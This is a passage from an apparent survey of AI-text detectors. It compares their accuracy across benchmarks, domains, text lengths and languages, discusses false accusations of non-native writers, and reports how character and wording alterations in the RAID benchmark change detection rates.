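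After training on Wikipedia, RoBERTa was 99.6% accurate on other Wikipedia articles but only 49.0% accurate on Reddit answers, where it caught one of the 500 machine-written answers. After training on arXiv abstracts, it caught 499 of them but also flagged 455 of the 500 human answers, so its accuracy was 54.4%. Although the two accuracies on Reddit are similar, a forum using the Wikipedia-trained detector would miss almost every machine-written answer, while one using the arXiv-trained detector would wrongly accuse most people who wrote their own.

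Other detectors did less badly on some of these pairs. ELECTRA, which is related to RoBERTa, was 87.9% accurate on Reddit after training on Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit was usually the best source to train on. Abstracts and peer reviews were the worst, which they attribute to the very specific style of academic writing.

A detector trained on one collection of academic writing can also fail on another. Doughman, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Limitations of Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, trained RoBERTa on M4's abstracts and tested it on abstracts from another dataset. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.33, the score a detector gets on a balanced test if it gives every text the same label. Some of the machine-written test abstracts came from Galactica, a model absent from the training data, so the generators changed as well as the collection. The classifier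 also relied heavily on punctuation and spacing, which may reflect how the abstracts were formatted.

Doughman and colleagues then sorted the abstracts by features such as sentence length. A classifier using GLTR's token rankings correctly identified almost none of the human abstracts with the longest sentences. GLTR doesn't measure sentence length, so long sentences presumably went with predictable wording. Results for such groups are open to some doubt because a group may contain few human texts, and the group with the highest share of nouns contained none.

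### Why the direction of error changes

The two vocabulary cut-offs show that the kind of error a detector makes can depend on which domain it was trained on. A detector that learned its cut-off on Wikipedia would label human-written abstracts as machine-written, while one that learned it on abstracts would miss machine-written Wikipedia articles. In general, a detector labels human texts as machine-written when both the human and machine texts in a new domain look more "machine-like" than those in training, and it misses machine texts when both look more "human-like".

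RoBERTa's results partly fit this account. The table's four test sources form six pairs, and in three of them, swapping the training and test sources also swaps the main kind of error. For example, RoBERTa missed most machine-written abstracts after training on Reddit, and flagged most human Reddit answers as machine-written after training on abstracts. Between Wikipedia and abstracts, its errors were the opposite of those a vocabulary count would cause, so it must have relied on something else.

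The generator also affects how well a detector transfers between domains. When ChatGPT replaced davinci-003 in both training and testing, the arXiv-trained RoBERTa was 95.9% accurate on Reddit and correctly classified 97.8% of the human answers, up from 9.0%. A classifier learns a boundary between human and machine texts, so training it on different machine abstracts can move that boundary and change how it classifies human writing.

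After training on WikiHow, RoBERTa was only 18.3% accurate at telling ChatGPT's Wikipedia articles from human ones. It labelled most of the human articles machine-written and most of ChatGPT's articles human. Changing the cut-off score could not fix this. At least one of the clues it relied on must have indicated the opposite on Wikipedia, just as good grammar indicates opposite things in reviews and news.

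Two detectors trained on the same data can also make opposite errors on the same texts. After training on Wikipedia articles by people and davinci-003, the GLTR classifier caught 99.0% of the machine-written Reddit answers but recognised only about 37% of the human ones. RoBERTa caught 0.2% of the machine-written answers and recognised 97.8% of the human ones.

### Why M4 and MAGE reach opposite conclusions

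Wang and colleagues say that detectors tend to mistake machine text for human text when the domain or generator is unseen. *MAGE* reports the opposite for unseen domains, where Longformer often mistook human text for machine text. It recognised 82.80% of human texts from familiar domains but only 38.05% from a new one, while the share of machine texts it caught hardly changed (98.27% and 98.75%).

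Part of the disagreement comes from combining tests on new generators with tests on new domains. When only the generator changes, the human texts still come from the same source, so almost all the additional errors are missed machine texts, as happened in both MAGE and M4. A new domain changes the human texts too, which makes detectors more likely to label them as machine-written. The summary from Wang and colleagues covers both kinds of test, so it emphasizes missed machine texts even though M4's domain tests produced many errors of both kinds.

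The training data also differed. Each M4 detector in these tests was trained on text from one domain and one generator, and MAGE's on text from nine domains and 27 generators. In the SemEval competition, where teams trained on all five of M4's English domains, many of the weaker detectors also tended to mislabel human writing as machine-generated.

*MAGE* attributes the Longformer detector's mistakes on human writing to how predictable some of that writing is. The researchers used Longformer, before it was trained to detect machine text, to measure perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. The human texts that the trained detector wrongly flagged had much lower perplexity than those it recognised, and about the same perplexity as the machine texts it caught. The worst affected sources were a set of short stories and both sets of news, which all had low average perplexity.

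This is probably not the whole explanation. FastText, which counts pairs of words and uses no pretrained language model, correctly classified 86% of human texts in familiar domains but only 54% in new ones. Machine texts outnumbered human ones by more than two to one in training, which may have led detectors to label unfamiliar writing as "machine" by default. Longformer still tended to label texts as "machine" after the researchers balanced the training data, but they tested this only on familiar domains.

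Neither summary applies to every new domain. A school worried about false accusations would need to know what share of human essays a detector correctly identifies as human, since an accuracy or average recall near 50% could result from either flagging human writing as AI or missing AI text. Resetting the detector's threshold using a few texts from the new domain can correct much of the imbalance between these errors, provided its scores still separate human from AI texts well.

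### RAID's eight domains

Dugan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each detector in each of RAID's domains, so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the human texts there. The table gives five detectors' detection rates on unaltered machine texts. Winston is a commercial detector. RADAR is a classifier built on the chat model Vicuna, and its makers trained it alongside a program that paraphrases machine text to evade detection. The last column gives the results for the RoBERTa classifier that Guo and colleagues trained on HC3.

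| Domain | Binoculars | GPTZero | Winston | RADAR | RoBERTa trained on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80.7% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 88.0% | 45.1% |
| Wikipedia | 76.7% | 62.8% | 54.9% | 76.8% | 48.7% |
| Reddit | 79.4% | 57.0% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 44.6% |
| Book summaries | 83.7% | 71.4% | 70.7% | 84.5% | 53.5% |
| Abstracts | 79.1% | 74.9% | 94.7% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| Film reviews | 80.1% | 70.5% | 72.9% | 14.1% | 65.3% |
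| Poems | 81.0% | 69.5% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 32.0% |
| Recipes | 76.6% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 88.5% | 5.9% |

RADAR detected 88.0% of the machine-written news articles but only 14.1% of the film reviews. The gap was even wider for ChatGPT and GPT-4. RADAR detected 99.9% of the news articles by each model, but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's reviews and 0.7% of GPT-4's, which is far worse than guessing.

Dugan and colleagues suggest that a lack of film reviews in RADAR's training data may explain this failure. But RADAR's human-written training texts came from WebText, a broad collection of web pages, and the researchers do not report how many reviews it contained.

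The HC3 classifier's 5.9% on recipes is barely better than guessing. Human and machine recipes in RAID both list the ingredients and then give numbered steps. But in HC3, Guo and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT's answers were more organised than people's and often proceeded step by step, so the classifier may have learned to associate that structure with ChatGPT. It gave at least one in twenty human recipes a score of about 0.998 out of 1, which is why the threshold had to be so high.

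Binoculars varied by only about seven points across the eight domains, but GLTR, another likelihood-based detector, caught 74.0% of the book summaries and 34.8% of the poems.

RAID sets a separate threshold for each domain to hold the false positive rate at 5%, so its detection rates don't show whether a detector with a single threshold would miss more machine text or wrongly flag more human text. RADAR needed a threshold of 0.022 for news and 0.997 for film reviews. If a website used the news threshold for everything, it would catch more machine-written reviews but wrongly flag more than 5% of the human ones.

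RADAR's overall detection rate of 70.9% partly hides its failure on film reviews, which make up less than 8% of RAID's texts. If all eight domains had equal weight, RADAR's average would be 67.9%. Either average would mislead a film website, for which GPTZero would be much more useful despite its lower overall rate of 66.5%.

A single "academic writing" category can also hide differences between fields. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, collected writing from science and technology, the humanities and the social sciences, then asked five models to polish it. For four of the five models, Binoculars had a higher F1 on the social sciences than on science and technology (0.80 and 0.71 with GPT-4o mini). RoBERTa classifiers trained separately for each field and model scored at least 0.98 in every case, so the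 field mattered much less when a detector had suitable training data.

### Why short texts are harder

A single word is weak evidence of who wrote a text, but a detector can combine the evidence from many words. Suppose that a detector averages a score over $n$ tokens, that the average score per token differs by $\mu$ between machine and human texts, and that individual token scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the tokens were independent, the distance between the two groups of texts, measured in standard deviations, would be

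$$d_n = \frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{n}.$$

A text four times as long would therefore give twice the separation. Real tokens aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

Wang and colleagues measured how length affects the detection of abstracts written by people and ChatGPT. They cut the abstracts to the first 1,000, 500, 250 or 125 characters, then trained and tested XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, at each length. The share of human texts recognised as human is again calculated from the published results.

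| Length | Accuracy | Human texts recognised | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full abstract | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 characters | 98.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| 500 characters | 96.8% | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| 250 characters | 96.4% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| 125 characters | 94.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |

The share of human abstracts wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to 8%, so an honest author would be roughly four times as likely to face an accusation. The fall from 99.0% to 94.5% looks modest by comparison, given that 125 characters is about 20 words.

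XLM-R's accuracy would have fallen from 98.9% at 1,000 characters to about 79% at 125 if it had only averaged independent evidence, with evenly spread scores and a threshold halfway between the two groups. Its actual accuracy at 125 characters was much higher, perhaps because it had trained on texts of that length and could learn how ChatGPT typically opens an abstract. Text of the same length from the middle of an abstract might be harder to classify.

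### Training on one length and testing on another

The HC3 experiments distinguish the effect of short texts from the effect of text lengths not seen in training. Guo and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on full English answers and another on single sentences, then tested each version on both. They reported F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training texts | Full answers | Single sentences |
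|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 99.82 | 81.89 |
| Single sentences | 99.40 | 98.43 |

The classifier trained on full answers scored nearly 18 points lower on single sentences. The one trained on sentences scored 98.43 on them, so most of the drop came from the mismatch in length. It also scored only slightly lower on full answers than the classifier trained on them. Length can therefore be seen or unseen during training, just like a domain or generator.

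Short texts themselves reduced the GLTR classifier's accuracy more. Its F1 fell from 98.26 on full answers to 71.58 on sentences, and training on sentences raised the sentence score only to 88.18. GLTR counts how many tokens fall into broad bands of predictability, and a sentence has few tokens to count. RoBERTa can also use the particular words and their order.

Guo and colleagues found two other ways to improve the full-answer classifier's results on sentences. Removing sentences with giveaway phrases, such as "AI assistant" or "Hmm", from the training answers raised its F1 from 81.89 to 87.17. Giving RoBERTa the question along with the text raised it to 92.68. A question-and-answer website could also supply the question, but an editor with an isolated paragraph would not have one.

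The minimum length for reliable detection varies across tests. Liu and colleagues found that several kinds of detector needed roughly 100 words to perform decently on academic texts written by humans and polished by models. XLM-R did well on about 20 words of an abstract, but it had been trained for that exact task, which was to recognise one generator's new abstracts.

### Which lengths the benchmarks leave out

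M4 contains few short texts. Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 1,000 characters for English, about 150 to 200 words, because OpenAI's detector was unreliable below that length, and they aimed for an equivalent length in other languages. The rule removed short Reddit answers from the human texts, and the prompts or generation settings often required the models to meet the minimum too. M4's main scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector handles a two-sentence Reddit reply.

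*MAGE* excluded very short and very long texts, and its human texts average 232 words. Human texts in RAID average 378 tokens. Some human answers in HC3 are brief, and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions are usually much longer, so length is an easy clue for a classifier.

None of the four benchmarks separately tests tweet-length social-media posts. Excerpts from longer texts are a poor substitute, because the first 125 characters of an abstract are still formal scientific prose, and a sentence from a ChatGPT answer was part of a longer explanation. A short post may contain slang, a joke or a reply to something the detector isn't given, so both its length and its kind of writing are unfamiliar.

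## Which languages and which writers are included

Most results so far are for English, the only language in MAGE and in RAID's main training and test sets. RAID's extra set, which includes its Czech and German texts, contains about 275 million words, according to Mobin and Islam. HC3 covers only English and Chinese, so M4, with seven languages, is the only one of the four that lets researchers compare a range of languages.

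### M4's cross-language grid

Wang and colleagues trained the multilingual classifier XLM-R on one language at a time and tested it on all seven. The table shows its accuracy when ChatGPT generated the machine texts. Guessing would give about 50%. The English figures pool M4's five English sources.

| Trained on | English | Chinese | Russian | Bulgarian | Indonesian | Urdu | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
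| English | 98.6% | 97.5% | 76.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% | 57.7% | 96.5% |
| Chinese | 61.8% | 99.4% | 63.1% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 81.8% | 62.7% |
| Russian | 59.1% | 92.6% | 97.5% | 81.7% | 76.9% | 55.5% | 86.2% |
| Bulgarian | 83.8% | 87.8% | 83.7% | 96.9% | 92.6% | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| Indonesian | 65.9% | 59.9% | 62.6% | 67.6% | 98.4% | 50.6% | 54.6% |
| Urdu | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 99.9% | 50.5% |
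| Arabic | 76.4% | 87.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 96.8% |
| All seven | 98.3% | 99.1% | 95.4% | 83.4% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

After training on English, XLM-R did almost as well on Chinese and Arabic as on English, but was only 57.7% accurate on Urdu. After training on Urdu, it was nearly perfect on Urdu and no better than guessing on the other languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that XLM-R does poorly on languages missing from its training data, noting Arabic as an exception.

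### Why the grid does not isolate language

Each non-English language in M4 has one source and at most two generators. Comparing the Arabic and Urdu columns therefore also means comparing Wikipedia with news.

The English-trained detector did well on M4's Arabic texts, which come from Wikipedia, and on the Chinese texts, which are answers to questions. Its training texts include both kinds of writing but no news. Its accuracy was between 57.7% and 80.8% on the other four languages, whose texts are news or, for Russian, a mixture of sources. The kind of writing explains this difference at least as well as the language does. It would also explain why the detector trained on Bulgarian news was 92.6% accurate on Indonesian news, although the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts.

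The detector trained on Urdu news failed on Bulgarian and Indonesian news, so domain cannot be the whole explanation either. The detector may have learned something specific to M4's Urdu texts.

Accuracy also depends on the generator. When davinci-003 replaced ChatGPT in the test texts, with language and source unchanged, the English-trained detector's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 54.1% on Russian, but only from 97.5% to 93.0% on Chinese. M4 has no davinci-003 texts in Arabic, Indonesian or Urdu, so this comparison can't be repeated for those languages. The prompts also differ between languages. For Arabic Wikipedia, the team asked for summaries of existing articles, while for English it asked for articles written from a title.

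Wu and colleagues say that M4's uneven coverage leads to unfair comparisons between languages. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026) make the same criticism in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI*.

A better design would include every domain in every language, with the same generators, prompts and decoding settings throughout. Suppose a detector had the following accuracies on such a benchmark.

| | Wikipedia | News |
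|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 75% |
| Urdu | 90% | 70% |

Switching from English to Urdu lowers the score by 5 points in either domain, and switching from Wikipedia to news lowers it by 20 points in either language. M4 includes only English Wikipedia, where the score is 95%, and Urdu news, where it is 70%. A reader with only those two scores can't tell how much of the 25-point gap comes from language and how much from domain.

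### Holding the kind of writing fixed

Using a single domain takes less work. For *MULTITuDE*, Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023) collected news articles in 11 languages and gave their titles to eight generators, for a total of 74,081 texts. They trained classifiers on English, Spanish or Russian, using about 1,000 human articles per language, and tested them on all 11 languages. The table gives macro-F1 for some of these languages, averaged over the generators and several multilingual classifiers.

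| Trained on | English | German | Spanish | Czech | Russian | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| English, three times the data | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
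| All three | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

When both the human and machine texts were news, classifiers trained on English did little better than guessing on Arabic, for which M4 had reported 96.5% accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable because the classifiers, generators and metrics differ, but M4's result does not show that English training generally works for Arabic.

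Training on one language helped detection in related languages. Russian was the best single training language for Ukrainian, and Spanish was the best for Portuguese and Catalan. Script also seems to matter. Czech is a Slavic language like Russian but uses the Latin alphabet, and training on Russian worked no better for it than training on Spanish. For Arabic and Chinese, which are unrelated to Russian but also use non-Latin scripts, training on Russian worked slightly better than training on Spanish, though these differences were not statistically significant.

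English was a poor choice of training language. Detectors trained on Spanish outperformed those trained on English even on German and Dutch, which are more closely related to English, and tripling the English data barely helped. Macko and colleagues suggest that English behaves differently because it dominates the text used to train language models, and they advise against using it as the default training language for multilingual detection.

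That advice may not hold outside news. Three of the same researchers later built *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of social-media posts. It has 472,097 texts in 22 languages from Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Seven generators produced the machine texts by paraphrasing each human post three times.

To compare languages fairly, the team trained and tested classifiers only on Telegram posts. English-trained classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.87 across all the test languages, compared with 0.86 for Spanish-trained and 0.84 for Russian-trained classifiers. They reached 0.97 on Hungarian, slightly above their 0.96 on English, although the two languages are unrelated. The average on Chinese was 0.73, and scores varied widely between classifiers. Training on the same amount of data, but with the three languages mixed, raised the overall AUROC to 0.91.

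The platform could matter as much as the language. In tests on English and Spanish posts, classifiers trained on Discord had an AUROC of 0.82 on Twitter, while those trained on Telegram had 0.95.

MultiSocial's results for whole languages are hard to interpret because the platforms are unevenly spread across languages. The two best ready-made classifiers had an average AUROC of only 0.65 on Slovenian. But 62% of the Slovenian test texts come from Gab, the hardest platform, where the same classifiers averaged 0.66 over all languages, so Slovenian may be no harder than any other language.

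MultiSocial also shows that scores on an English-only benchmark are a poor guide to performance in other languages. The Longformer classifier from MAGE had an AUROC of 0.65 on English posts, 0.43 on Spanish and 0.34 on Arabic. Quaremba and colleagues found a similar drop for RADAR on a sample from the same benchmark, from 0.69 in English to 0.33 in Russian. But a RoBERTa classifier trained on the Chinese half of HC3 did better on English posts (0.90) than on Chinese ones (0.81).

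### Giving every language the same domains and generators

DetectRL-X, the 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, comes close to the full design. Each of its eight languages has texts from the same six domains and four generators. All the human texts date from before 2022. The benchmark has 3,456,000 texts, counting altered copies and other variants.

Differences between languages are small on this benchmark. The average macro-F1 of four detectors ranged from 80.5% for Russian to 85.6% for Arabic. The researchers also sorted the languages by complexity, based on word forms and distance from English, but found no clear relationship between complexity and score. A trained mDeBERTa classifier scored above 99% in every language.

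That classifier still scored about 97% on languages missing from its training data. Many of M4's low cross-language scores are therefore probably due to its narrow training sets, each drawn from one source and one generator. The 97% result applies only to the two-label task. When the researchers added machine-refined human text as a third label, the classifier's macro-F1 on unseen languages was 76.3%.

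*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. Each language has 1,000 human texts in each of four domains (academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews) and an equal number from each of three generators (GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2). Altered copies bring the total to 84,000 texts. The table gives AUROC on unaltered texts. LRR is a likelihood-based detector that also uses how highly a model ranked each token.

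| Detector | Telugu | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| LRR | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| XLM-R, large version, trained on the benchmark | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

Hindi was the hardest of the three languages for Binoculars and the easiest for LRR, so how hard it is to detect machine text in Hindi depends on the detector.

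The domains differ across languages even though the counts are equal. The creative texts are song lyrics in Telugu and mostly poetry in the other two languages. This difference could explain part of the gap between Telugu and Hindi.

SHAKTI, the benchmark by Agrahari and colleagues, covers only Hindi, so it can't show whether Hindi is harder for detectors than English. Its 1,006,800 texts consist of 83,900 written by people, 503,400 written by eight generators and 419,500 altered copies, spread over essays, news, Wikipedia and question answering. Unlike IndicDetect, it includes a generator made for Indian languages, Sarvam-1, so it can show whether a detector that works on ChatGPT's Hindi also works on that model's text.

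The human essays in SHAKTI come from 126 students aged 18 to 20, who all wrote about travel for a competition. These essays make up less than 0.2% of the human texts, so a detector could get an excellent overall score on SHAKTI even if it flagged all of them as AI-written.

### Script, tokenisation and weaker generators

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Many tokenisers were trained mainly on English, so they keep a common English word whole but may break a Tamil word into many fragments. Because perplexity is an average over tokens, the number of fragments affects it.

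Suppose a language model assigns an English sentence and a Tamil sentence the same total log-probability, −40. If the English sentence has 20 tokens, its log-perplexity is 40/20 = 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the Tamil sentence has 80 tokens, its log-perplexity is 40/80 = 0.5 and its perplexity is about 1.6. Although the two sentences are equally probable under the model, a perplexity threshold chosen for English would make the Tamil one look machine-written.

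A second effect works in the opposite direction, because a model trained on little Tamil predicts it badly, which raises the perplexity of both human and machine texts. Binoculars divides one per-token average by another, so the number of tokens cancels out, but the poor predictions still affect the score.

*Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) tests Binoculars on news in 18 languages from a later version of MULTITuDE. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the machine texts in English, 24% in Spanish, 76% in German, and all of them in Arabic, Czech and Russian. It rarely flagged human texts in any language. Fast-DetectGPT missed 1.7% of the machine texts in English and 58% on average. La Cava and Tagarelli attribute these failures to fragmented words and less stable probability estimates, especially in non-Latin scripts and in languages with many accented letters.

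The threshold is probably at least part of the problem. On MultiSocial's posts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.72 in Russian and 0.74 in Czech, not far below its 0.80 in English. If it ranks news as well as it ranks posts, a separate threshold for each language would catch some of the machine texts it now misses.

The same issue can distort a multilingual average. LRR's AUROC on MultiSocial was 0.94 in Hungarian, 0.93 in Czech and at least 0.75 in every language except Catalan and Scottish Gaelic. It was only 0.75 when all the languages were pooled. A pooled AUROC also compares machine texts in one language with human texts in another, so it falls if typical scores differ between languages, even when a detector ranks texts well within each language.

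Generators also write some languages worse than others, and including equal numbers of texts for each language and generator does not correct this. In MULTITuDE, most generators wrote in the requested language more than 95% of the time. LLaMA 65B did so just over 85% of the time, and it failed mostly in Arabic and Chinese, which its training had not covered. A classifier can learn to recognise text in the wrong language without learning to detect fluent machine-written Arabic. Its score would then fall on text from a generator that writes Arabic well.

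Too little variety can have a similar effect. Devalla and colleagues found that with a fixed prompt, nearly all the machine-written academic texts in Telugu began with almost the same sentence. They instead built a prompt from four keywords in each human text.

### Non-native writers

Even within one language, a detector's accuracy on human texts can depend on who wrote them. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but very few of the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study.

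The proposed explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest.

This comparison has the same weakness as M4's grid, because the two groups differ in more than their first language. Schoolchildren wrote the American essays, while exam candidates wrote the TOEFL essays. The candidates were Chinese students, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), so the results may not apply to native speakers of other languages, such as Spanish.

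A second experiment in the 2023 study partly addressed this objection by changing the wording of the same essays. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, and they flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified their vocabulary. This is good evidence that word choice affects the scores.

The researchers also checked 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. Abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity (p = 0.035). This supports the explanation but does not show how often a detector would flag those abstracts.

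*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues that there was not yet enough evidence to say that detectors were biased against non-native writers, although such bias would be unsurprising in detectors that rely on perplexity. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a reply from Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities. Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. The 2026 paper itself is about autistic writers, for whom earlier evidence of false accusations was only anecdotal.

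The largest test so far, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), compares 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors at the company Wordvice. The author and content are the same in each pair, and only the English changes. The paper measures false positive rates on documents from 2018 to 2022, when machine-written text was unlikely.

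| Detector | FPR before editing | FPR after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE's classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% |

After a native speaker polished the documents, MAGE's classifier produced fewer false positives, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more documents. If non-native English triggered the detectors, editing should have reduced false positives for both. A second analysis in the paper found changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes. More heavily edited documents generally had larger changes in score. Park and colleagues consider the changes large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors they tested.

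The study has no comparable manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether non-native writers face more false accusations than native ones. GLTR's 99.9% most likely comes from a badly set threshold, which would flag native writers too. The texts are also long, with a median of 950 words. The near-zero rate for Binoculars is reassuring for academic manuscripts of that length, but it may not hold for short exam essays.

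### Whether the four benchmarks could reveal such a bias

None of these benchmarks records the first language of its human writers. M4's paper abstracts and peer reviews almost certainly include many by non-native English speakers, and so do RAID's abstracts, but a tester can't separate these texts from the rest to measure how often a detector wrongly flags them as AI-written.

RAID has about 2,000 human abstracts, so a detector with a 5% FPR flags 100 of them. Suppose non-native speakers wrote 400 of the abstracts, including 80 of the flagged ones. RAID would report a 5% FPR, even though the rate would be 20% (80/400) for non-native speakers and 1.25% (20/1,600) for the other writers.

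The IELTS essays by second-language writers in the 2025 shared task come closer to testing whether detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often. The organisers' classifier had low accuracy on these essays, but that figure counts both human essays labelled as machine-written and machine texts that the classifier missed. A proper test would give native and non-native writers the same assignment, keep the lengths similar, and report each group's false positive rate at the same threshold.

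For the paper abstracts in M4 and RAID, someone could look up the authors' countries, as the 2023 study did for ICLR papers, but a country is an unreliable guide to a person's first language. This wouldn't work for the Reddit texts in all four benchmarks, because most Reddit users write under pseudonyms.

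## Which altered texts are included

Some benchmarks contain several adversarial variants of the same machine-written text, which are copies changed in ways that might mislead a detector. Each variant has the same generator, prompt and subject as the original, so if a detector catches 80% of the originals and 50% of the variants, the changes caused the drop in detection.

What the fall means in practice depends on who is assumed to have altered the text. For RAID, Dugan and colleagues assume this person knows nothing about the detector and has only one try. A student whose teacher won't say which detector the school uses is roughly in that position. But if a marketing firm can run its articles through the client's own detector and revise them until they pass, we can infer little about the firm from RAID's results.

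### RAID's eleven alterations

Six of the alterations change characters or layout. They swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, insert invisible spaces, add visible spaces, add paragraph breaks, change capitals or change digits. Four change words by using British spelling, adding common misspellings, deleting articles ("a", "an" and "the") or substituting synonyms. In the last, another language model paraphrases the whole text.

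Dugan and colleagues checked samples by hand and limited most alterations so that readers would not notice them. For example, the program that changes capitals affects 5% of the words, while the one that swaps in look-alike characters replaces every letter it can. RAID applies each alteration at only one strength, so it can't show how detection falls as a text is changed more. Differences in detection between two alterations also partly reflect how much of the text each one changes.

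The checks did not prevent some odd results. In an example from the paper, a short film review generated by Cohere, the synonym program changed the actor Paul Walker's name to "Scott Davis", and the digit program changed the year 2011 to "0346". Someone passing the review off as their own would be unlikely to leave these errors in, so some of RAID's altered copies test whether a detector can handle damaged text more than whether it can catch careful cheating.

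The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. The last column is for the larger version of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, which was trained on GPT-2's output. The bottom row is a simple mean of the eleven rates for altered texts.

| Alteration | Binoculars | GPTZero | Originality | RADAR | RoBERTa (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 66.5% | 85.0% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| Look-alike characters | 37.7% | 66.2% | 9.3% | 59.3% | 21.3% |
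| Invisible spaces | 99.1% | 66.2% | 4.9% | 82.2% | 99.9% |
| Extra spaces | 70.1% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 66.1% | 40.1% |
| Extra paragraph breaks | 71.7% | 66.2% | 85.1% | 73.7% | 55.1% |
| Changed capitals | 73.8% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 70.4% | 19.3% |
| Changed digits | 77.1% | 65.8% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 51.7% |
| British spelling | 78.2% | 64.9% | 83.6% | 70.8% | 52.4% |
| Misspellings | 78.0% | 65.1% | 78.6% | 69.5% | 39.5% |
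| Missing articles | 74.3% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 33.2% |
| Synonyms | 43.5% | 61.0% | 96.5% | 67.5% | 79.4% |
| Paraphrase | 80.3% | 64.0% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 72.9% |
| Mean of the eleven | 71.3% | 63.9% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 51.3% |

Replacing letters with look-alike characters lowers Originality's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3% and halves that of Binoculars, but lowers GPTZero's by only 0.3 points. A computer treats a look-alike letter as a different character, so the tokenizer splits a familiar word into rare tokens. This probably makes the text too unpredictable for a likelihood-based detector to classify as machine-written.

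The means hide nearly all of this variation. Binoculars, Originality and RADAR have means within two points of one another, although RADAR's rates range from 59.3% to 82.2% and Originality's from 4.9% to 96.7%. Each mean gives the eleven alterations equal weight, but an editor may mostly see one kind. Originality would work very well for an editor who expects paraphrased submissions but would be almost useless against look-alike characters.

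Even the order of the means is fragile. Without invisible spaces, Originality's mean rises to 76.8% and that of Binoculars falls to 68.5%.

### When an alteration raises the score

Binoculars catches more of the texts with invisible spaces (99.1%) than of the original texts (79.6%). Dugan and colleagues observe that this alteration seems to make detectors give every text the same label. If so, the 99.1% has little to do with recognising machine authorship, and Binoculars would also flag a human text that had picked up invisible characters, perhaps from a web page.

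RAID appears to contain the texts needed to check this. Its total of 6,287,820 texts is exactly twelve times the number of unaltered texts, including human ones, so the human texts must have altered copies too. RAID gives no separate false positive rate for those altered copies.

Other test designs rule out such a check. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that offers twelve alterations and applies them only to machine texts. The human texts and the threshold stay the same, which allows a clean comparison of the same machine texts before and after alteration. But a detector that treated any sign of tampering as proof of machine authorship would get a perfect score, because none of the human texts are altered.

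Paraphrasing and synonyms raise some scores for a different reason. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector goes from 56.7% to 72.9% on paraphrased texts and to 79.4% on texts with synonyms. RAID's paraphraser is based on the language model T5, and its synonyms come from another model, BERT. Both date from about the same time as GPT-2 and RoBERTa and have similar training data. Dugan and colleagues suspect that the alterations accidentally made the texts more like the detector's training data. A language model's paraphrase is itself machine text, and a detector may recognize the paraphraser's output more easily than the original generator's.

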